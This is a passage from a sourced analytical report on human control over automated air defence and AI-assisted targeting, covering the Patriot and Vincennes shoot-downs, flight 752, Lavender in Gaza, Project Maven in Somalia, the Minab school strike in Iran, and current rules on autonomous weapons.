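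The crew of the Vincennes had disbelieved or misread a correct computer. The Patriot crew believed one that was wrong. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traced the mistake to several causes:

- The Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles covered models from all over the world, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
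- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit had not warned the crew.
- The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

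The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also found that they had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The Vincennes crew could have caught their mistake by looking at another display, but the Patriot crew had little else to look at. Telling operators to trust the computer more might have prevented the Vincennes disaster but would have made the Patriot one more likely. Both crews needed a quick, independent way to check what they had been told.

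### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado incident, some units put their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing, but left the rest of the system in automatic mode. About ten days later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready".

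John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The officer only wanted the crews to prepare, but with the system in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was enough for it to fire. The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, searched for a target with its own seeker, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

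No one had decided to fire, but the officer had taken the launchers off standby, and he could still have ordered the crew to destroy the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The case is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the board would have punished the nearest officer for a danger that the system's design and the improvised standby rule had created together.

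### Few missiles and many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and identified three main failings. The electronic identification system worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust it, an approach much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

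Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. At one mistake in every 1,000 sorties, there would have been 41 false alarms, and more than four alarms in five would have been wrong. To judge how far to trust an alarm, operators therefore need to know how many enemy missiles to expect as well as the software's overall accuracy.

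Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war destroyed friendly aircraft. The board also examined an incident in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it, hurting nobody. Ding identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and says the Patriot's radar had locked on to it.

### Why monitoring is harder than operating

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate in 2004, after a general had asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shoot-downs did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Commanders would also accept far more risk of error in a nuclear war.

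Hawley argues that automation changes the operator's job without making it easier. An operator who controls a weapon directly has to keep track of what is happening to do the work. An operator who monitors an automated system has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and can lose track without any immediate consequence. When something unusual happens, the monitoring operator is slower to notice it and must then work out the situation before acting.

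Like Bainbridge, Hawley thinks automation increases the need for training. Monitors have to understand how the software classifies targets to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and instructors find it hard to simulate the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. Before the war, the Army had instead given crews less training and chosen less experienced people. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

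He does not oppose automatic air defence. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when the system deserves trust, and developers to test it with operators while the design can still be changed.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly shoot-down less likely but left crews too little time to stop many ballistic missiles. In Hawley's view, the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The Patriot fired no more missiles, and luckily Iraq launched no more that it needed to stop.

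The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This would have stopped the accidental launch at the F/A-18. It might not have saved the Tornado because, according to the British account, the crew that shot it down did decide to fire.

Training changed less. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and teach operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a more demanding course, with good results, but the Army bought some of the equipment without adopting the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short, that crews changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that they still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

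### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators found that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it to north, so it showed every target 107 degrees off its true bearing. According to Janes (2020), the system was a Tor-M1, and the crew believed the airliner was approaching from the southwest rather than from the airport.

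The launcher had detected a real aircraft, and the operator decided that it was a threat. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reported that the airliner was hit around five minutes after take-off, so he had less than about five minutes to decide.

The coordination centre could probably have told the operator what the aircraft was. Canadian investigators noted in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that the military had the flight plan, had cleared the take-off, and was receiving civilian radar data. The operator tried to contact the centre, could not get through, and fired anyway. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian finding that he was not authorised to fire without an order from the centre.

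Iran's rules required approval before firing, but the launcher could fire without it. A lock that only the coordination centre could release would have prevented the launch. It would also have left the unit defenceless against a real attack whenever its link to the centre failed, which may be why armed forces are reluctant to install one.

In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the unit's commander and several others to prison. Canada's government held Iran's civilian and military authorities fully responsible. According to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*, the Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but they criticised Iran for not examining all the military's failings. Iran had also prevented Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from fully examining the site. Iran's account of the misaligned launcher is plausible, but outsiders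 have nothing like the Vincennes tapes to check it against.

### Shoot-downs since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for an incoming missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship was of the same class as the Vincennes and also used Aegis. Its crew had been defending against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen. In a report released a year later, Navy investigators blamed, among other things, too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a failure by others on the ship to challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

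Several causes of the earlier shoot-downs recurred. As in 1988, the crew expected an attack, and people around the captain did not correct a wrong identification. Computers had improved in the 36 years since then, but someone still needed to question the first identification. As in 2003, the crew mistook a returning friendly aircraft for a missile.

Three days later, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after being damaged near Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Thirty-eight of the 67 people on board died. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded close to the aircraft. His acknowledgement doesn't establish whether the air defence crew mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a drone nearby. As at Bandar Abbas and Tehran, an airliner was flying near air defences on alert for an attack.

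### The engagements that went right

Most inquiries leave out successful engagements, but the Defense Science Board judged that eight of the Patriot's nine ballistic missile engagements in 2003 succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles engaged caused damage or deaths. A supervisor who had delayed every launch might have saved the Tornado but let one of these missiles through.

Air defences can also cause deaths by failing to fire. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Ding explains that the battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but had not treated the problem as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

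In the month to 2 July 1988, just before the Vincennes disaster, American forces in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. This shows that crews usually dealt with suspicious aircraft without shooting them down, but not how often a person had to correct a wrong identification. To measure that, navies would have to study the occasions when crews held their fire as closely as they study the shoot-downs. The Vincennes tapes recorded what Aegis detected and many of the buttons its operators pressed, but not what the captain did at his console.

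## Human approval of targets proposed by software in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

With decision-support systems, a person formally approves each attack that the software proposes, but outsiders have no records like the Vincennes tapes to show what that person knew. To judge whether the approval amounts to control, they need to know whether the approver had enough information to recognise a bad target, enough time to use it, and the power to refuse. The main evidence so far is testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about Gaza, counts of American strikes in Somalia, and leaks about an unpublished inquiry into an American strike on a school in Iran.

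### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets told him that Lavender learned from surveillance data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

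The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer described his contribution as a "stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

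At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors, because those the officers described mostly involved men: police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a fighter, and people using a fighter's old phone. In the last case, a reviewer with ten minutes and the phone's history might have noticed that it had changed hands.

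The 90 per cent figure is uncertain. Staff could compare Lavender's results only with other intelligence, which may also have been wrong. The officers also said that commanders sometimes lowered the score at which a person became a target. Lowering it adds people whose identification is less certain, so an accuracy rate measured on one list may not apply to the next.

Commanders had made other decisions before the reviewer saw a name. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. With a fixed allowance, an officer could approve a strike by checking that the estimate of civilian deaths was within the limit, without judging whether that attack was proportionate. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his home, where his family was likely to be. One officer said that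 forces had sometimes bombed a house after the target had left it.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how most reviewers worked. The Guardian published them on the same day, but this was not independent confirmation because Abraham had shared the testimony with the newspaper. The officers were, however, describing conduct that reflected badly on themselves, and later reporting has supported some of what they said. The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new Hamas members from data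 on known ones. This is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had continued to follow the law.

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17 per cent of the total. Other fighters may have died without being identified, and the military disputed the figures. The comparison also includes deaths from every kind of attack, so it cannot show how often Lavender was wrong.

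The 20-second figure still rests on testimony. If the officers are right, the reviewer could refuse a target but rarely had a reason to, because the army did not require anyone to look for one. The army also chose to allow so little time, since most men asleep at home would still have been there ten minutes later. In that case, the reviewer was close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button when a light comes on. If the military is right and analysts independently examined each target, they had the information that the person in that example lacks. Records of which files each reviewer opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute.

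### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for using AI in targeting. It began by training software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the American company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows video, radar, satellite images and text on one display.

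Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined what happened when the Pentagon introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. He carried out the study for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, in partnership with The Intercept. It compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

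| Measure | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average per strike. The higher average is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a few more or fewer would change the comparison.

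The number of strikes matters because Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. Software that makes each strike safer can still lead to more civilian deaths if armed forces use it to strike more often. With 153 strikes instead of 64, the average number of civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total the same.

But the study does not show that Maven caused the extra strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which loosened the rules for strikes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let people lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could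 have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

The dates can help separate some of the causes. From March to December 2017, American forces in Somalia had the looser rules but not yet Maven. If strikes and civilian deaths had already risen in those nine months, the rules would be the more likely explanation, whereas a rise only after December would strengthen the case against Maven. Comparing whole two-year periods would not show this difference. Comparing strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not would be better still, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

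The study found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which is a fair answer to people who say it did. But if the looser rules were increasing harm at the same time, the data could not show a modest reduction from Maven.

The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported Airwars' estimate that American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the military admitted to two. The minimum figures in the 2026 study add up to 104 for four of those years, so Airwars must have added deaths or reclassified some since 2020. Such revisions are normal, but they could affect one period more than the other.

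These counts do not record what the person approving a strike saw or how long they had, but the rule changes may have reduced that person's power to refuse. Under the near-certainty standard, an officer who doubted a target had a clear reason to reject it. After the rules changed, an officer with the same doubts, information and time might have had to approve it.

### A vehicle near Barisha

The study also describes an attack in Syria in which the division of labour between software and people is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two friends who were driving a man named Barakat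 home from work at an olive press, and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Going by the public account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander then judged it to be a threat. The commander had to decide quickly, during a raid and 300 metres from the compound, so a lack of time is a better excuse here than in the accounts from Gaza. But the decision was needed only because the software had pointed out something that nobody would otherwise have attacked. An accurate detector can still add to the number of deaths if its users know nothing about a newly detected object except that it is there.

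Early versions of Maven often failed to identify objects correctly. Bot Mutiny cites the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. Air Force Times repeats later Pentagon figures, published in 2024, of about 60 per cent overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since then, and these figures measure only the recognition of objects in images, not the judgement of whether a visible building is a barracks or a school.

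### The pace of the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System was already a routine part of planning strikes when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose weapons for them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, provided a further layer of reasoning within Maven.

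American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month. The Washington Institute, citing a military fact sheet, gives more than 13,000 after 38 days, which implies that the pace fell to about 320 targets a day after the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds.

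Cooper's remark was about processing information, and neither it nor the strike totals show how long anyone spent approving a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, and that commanders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

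The speed had benefits. The head of US Air Force special operations said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Speed matters for a warning that a missile battery has just switched on its radar, which is useless half an hour later, but information that a building has been a school for ten years would have been just as useful the next day.

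### How a school became a target

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. O'Connor reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media have reported higher figures, including 168 children and 14 adults. In March a preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, but the government has not directly accepted responsibility or published the inquiry's findings. Most of what outsiders know about the decision therefore comes from satellite images, leaks and anonymous officials.

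In 2013 the school in Minab was inside the compound of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as part of the base in February 2026. According to Just Security, Central Command officers used that classification to create the coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images. Anyone who checked could have seen what looked like a school, and the school had been online for years.

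A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but its findings never reached the target database. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. When The New York Times published its account in March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

Before the war, the Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports that the regional commands lost more than 90 per cent of these staff, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The Pentagon also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Nobody has shown that one of these specialists would have found the school. Ten people could not have rechecked 1,000 targets in a day, but they could have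 reviewed old entries in the weeks before the attack.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed checking. According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

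A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its conclusion about the point of impact means that the mistake happened before launch, when people had a chance to correct it, but not that anyone knew the building was a school when they aimed at it. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

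The official explanation has not always matched this sequence. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) quoted Cooper telling Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", a base used by the Revolutionary Guards. Even on such a base, the building would still have been a school, and planners who knew that would have had to consider the children inside.

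If CNN's sources are right, the commanders were in a much better position to question a target than the officer with 20 seconds in Gaza. They had the power to refuse, and they had been told that the intelligence was unreliable. They also had time, since the United States chose when to start the war and the building was a fixed target. They may not have known that this target was a school, but a warning that a file is years out of date is a reason to check, especially given planners' legal duty to verify targets.

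It might partly excuse them if the software attached the same alert to hundreds of old files, because the one on the school would not have stood out and taking every alert seriously could have meant delaying much of the first day's bombing. But that many alerts would have been a reason to delay it, or to strike only the targets that staff had rechecked. The public evidence does not show how many files carried an alert.

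More junior officers probably had less power to object. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had complained in a 2024 book that rules of engagement restricted soldiers too much. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted Trump's claims about earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. An analyst deciding whether to hold up a target would have known both facts, though neither proves that anyone kept quiet about Minab.

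### What part the software played

Several accounts reject the idea that AI caused the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that people's choices over many years led to the attack. The Washington Post (2026) traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. O'Connor, however, refers to media reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings.

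These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maven could have contributed in at least three ways. It could have proposed the school as a target by itself, though there is no public evidence that it did. It could have taken an old entry from the intelligence agency's database and ranked it high enough for the first day's list. Or it could have had no effect on this entry but let the military prepare so many targets so quickly that nobody rechecked the old ones. Baker's argument is strongest against the first possibility, and the "expediency" that CNN's sources describe fits the third.

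Outsiders cannot yet choose between them. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how the military was using Maven in Iran. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes, but notes that the Pentagon has not disclosed its exact role at Minab. If Maven supported nearly every strike, its use in this one is weak evidence. Investigators would need Maven's records of when the school was added to the list, what rank it received and which warnings appeared on the approver's screen.

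NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. According to the American account, which China rejected, planners meant to hit a military supply office but got its location wrong, and databases that should have alerted them still had the embassy at its old address. The CIA had proposed the target without any AI, in a campaign far slower than the one in Iran, so old data and weak checks are enough to cause such a mistake.

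That supports people who blame the planners, but it doesn't show that the software played no part. A military that knows its records contain old errors takes a greater risk if it starts using them faster. Suppose one entry in 1,000 describes a school or clinic as a military building. A force that strikes ten targets a day from those records can expect to hit a school or clinic about every three months, and one that strikes 1,000 a day can expect to hit one on the first day. Feldstein similarly warns that a flaw in a system that combines so much intelligence can have outsized effects.

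Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the attack was "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines". Aliran's *The machine and the schoolhouse*, a critical commentary, explains that this was because a person had made the final decision. A person does seem to have approved the strike, but a rule that requires only a human decision is easy to satisfy. The commanders at Minab satisfied it by approving a target even though its file carried a warning, which they chose not to act on.

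### Software that catches mistakes

The best defence of targeting software is that, in this case, it made some checks that people did not. One tool detected that the site had changed, and another flagged the intelligence as old. If CNN's sources are right, the children might have lived had commanders paid more attention to these findings.

Software could do more to check targets. The Decoder summarises reporting in which some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person. The school in Minab would have been easy to identify this way, because it had a website with photographs of its pupils. A program could check every target overnight, which no team of ten could do, and repeat the check just before launch.

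Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from a false assumption that nobody challenges, and AI that simply copies existing procedures can make the same mistake faster. He thinks having someone check a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it.

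That argument is persuasive for Minab, where another check before launch could have revealed the false assumption. It is less useful for Lavender, because the Israeli reviewers had no public source comparable to Google Maps that could show a person was not in Hamas. A second program could look for signs that a phone had changed owners, but it would draw on much the same surveillance data as the first and might repeat its mistakes.

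The military could make the software withhold a target until a named analyst had looked at a recent image and recorded what it showed. More warnings would not help if commanders could still dismiss them all at once. The requirement would resemble the lock that could have stopped the launcher that destroyed flight 752, but its drawback would be much smaller because an attacker can usually strike a building a day later. Commanders could still order analysts to approve everything, but the analysts could later be asked about that order.

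### What the military learned

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. According to Cohen, Central Command never ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that a separate investigation, led by someone outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. The investigation reached Central Command in April, but the official said it needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

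Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut* quotes Cooper's testimony that the school was the "one incident that we've had after more than 13,000 strikes". Other findings cast doubt on such a low error rate. The Human Rights Activists News Agency estimates that the war has killed at least 1,700 Iranian civilians, and the UN mission found that an American strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd killed 22 people on the same day as the school strike. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. It has also kept only one of its ten specialists in civilian harm, which makes it less likely to discover its other mistakes.

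On 26 May Cooper sent his forces a memo about their duty to protect civilians, which he said applied to "Every target nomination. Every strike. Every engagement." A spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was a "general reminder" (*In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). In the passages Breaking Defense published, Cooper tells people to use judgement before they fire, but he neither requires anyone to recheck old intelligence nor prevents a commander from bypassing a warning.

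Crogan feared that armed forces with automated targeting would continue their routines without revising them. The aftermath of the Minab strike is some of the better evidence for this, although secrecy rather than speed seems to have prevented the revision. The investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike and had months to work out what went wrong. CNN's sources said the findings could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran to avoid another mistake, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see them.

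## What governments' rules require of human control

In his memo, Cooper reminded American forces to protect civilians but did not require any specific action. Many rules on autonomous weapons have the same weakness. To see how much they require, it helps to check who must judge an attack, when, and with what information.

Three texts matter most. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy. The ICRC proposed rules for a treaty in August 2026. In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a report that sets out elements of a possible international agreement.

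| | US directive | ICRC proposals | Geneva report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must judge | Commanders and operators | Whoever plans and launches the attack | Humans, though states disagree about their role |
| When | During planning or use | Mostly before launch | Possibly only before launch |
| What they must know | How the weapon works and what it is doing | Enough to anticipate and limit its effects | Enough to understand its use and likely effects |
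| Software that only proposes targets | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Legal force | Binding within the Pentagon | None yet | None yet |

All three leave out software such as Lavender and Maven, because it does not attack anything by itself. The people who approve its targets still have to obey the laws of war, including Article 57. But none of these texts specifies how long they must spend on a file or what it must contain.

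### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not "appropriate". Because this requirement applies to design, a weapon can meet it even if nobody exercises that judgement in a particular attack. The people who order an attack or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act "with appropriate care" and within the law.

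The rules do not require a person to approve each target. Before development starts, officials check that the design allows for judgement in planning as well as in use, so a commander could make all the judgements hours before the attack. This resembles Wood's idea that people should be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop.

The directive entitles operators to information mainly about the machine. The machine must have controls that trained operators can easily understand, show them what state it is in, and give them a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The directive does not require that operators be told about the target area or the reasons for proposing each target, both of which Article 36 demands.

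The most concrete requirement is that a weapon finish its attack within a period and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. There is no maximum period or area. The munition that searched farmland for two hours and hit a radar beside a clinic would probably have met this requirement, since the officer intended a two-hour search of that area.

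In the United States, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also approve any substantial change to a weapon's software, targets or surroundings, which partly addresses Schwarz's worry about constant updates. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, when time is short or many targets arrive at once. The Phalanx would be exempt, while an American version of the Harpy would need approval. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the whole review for "urgent military need".

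The review's effect is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. In 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners he could not comment on individual weapons. The United States may have built nothing that needed approval, or kept the reviews secret.

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a separate targeting program. A weapon with built-in software that points out or ranks targets counts as "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator still chooses what to attack. It must then meet the general standards for design, testing and training, but it does not need the senior review. It would keep this classification even if the operator approved every suggestion in two seconds.

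The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026. GlobalSpec, which keeps a database of technical standards, listed the January 2023 version as the latest in mid-2026. In July, Tan (2026) still argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that react to a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people, rather than leave the choice to use them to commanders. The quoted phrase also appears in the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

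Its main reason is that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to want these weapons. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at anyone who matches a profile could hardly meet that standard. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would get these weapons.

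Autonomous weapons could still attack objects, but only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank does not become civilian in this way, so a decision about tanks goes out of date more slowly.

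The ICRC also wants to keep two rules from the Geneva group's draft. One bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other requires autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Either rule could be a problem for a weapon that relies on a trained neural network, depending on how much unpredictability governments accept.

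These proposals would change more than the directive does. Under the ban, an army could not let a quadcopter decide by itself whether the man with one hand up beside the clinic was surrendering. Lawyers could also check compliance before any fighting by looking at the target profile, without working out what an operator was thinking. But foreign inspectors would find checking compliance difficult, because a software update could turn a weapon that recognises vehicles into one that recognises people.

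The ban would harm civilians if machines became better than soldiers at sparing them, as Arkin expects. It would also leave some dangers in place. The restriction on targets would not have protected the patients in the clinic, because the radar truck next to it was a military objective by nature. They would have depended on the rule limiting a weapon's effects, and lawyers could argue about whether two hours over farmland was too long.

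### The Geneva experts' report

The Geneva group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the resulting report at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The report contains a definition, a statement that the laws of war apply, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. It also requires control and human judgement over autonomous weapons, to ensure that attacks are lawful.

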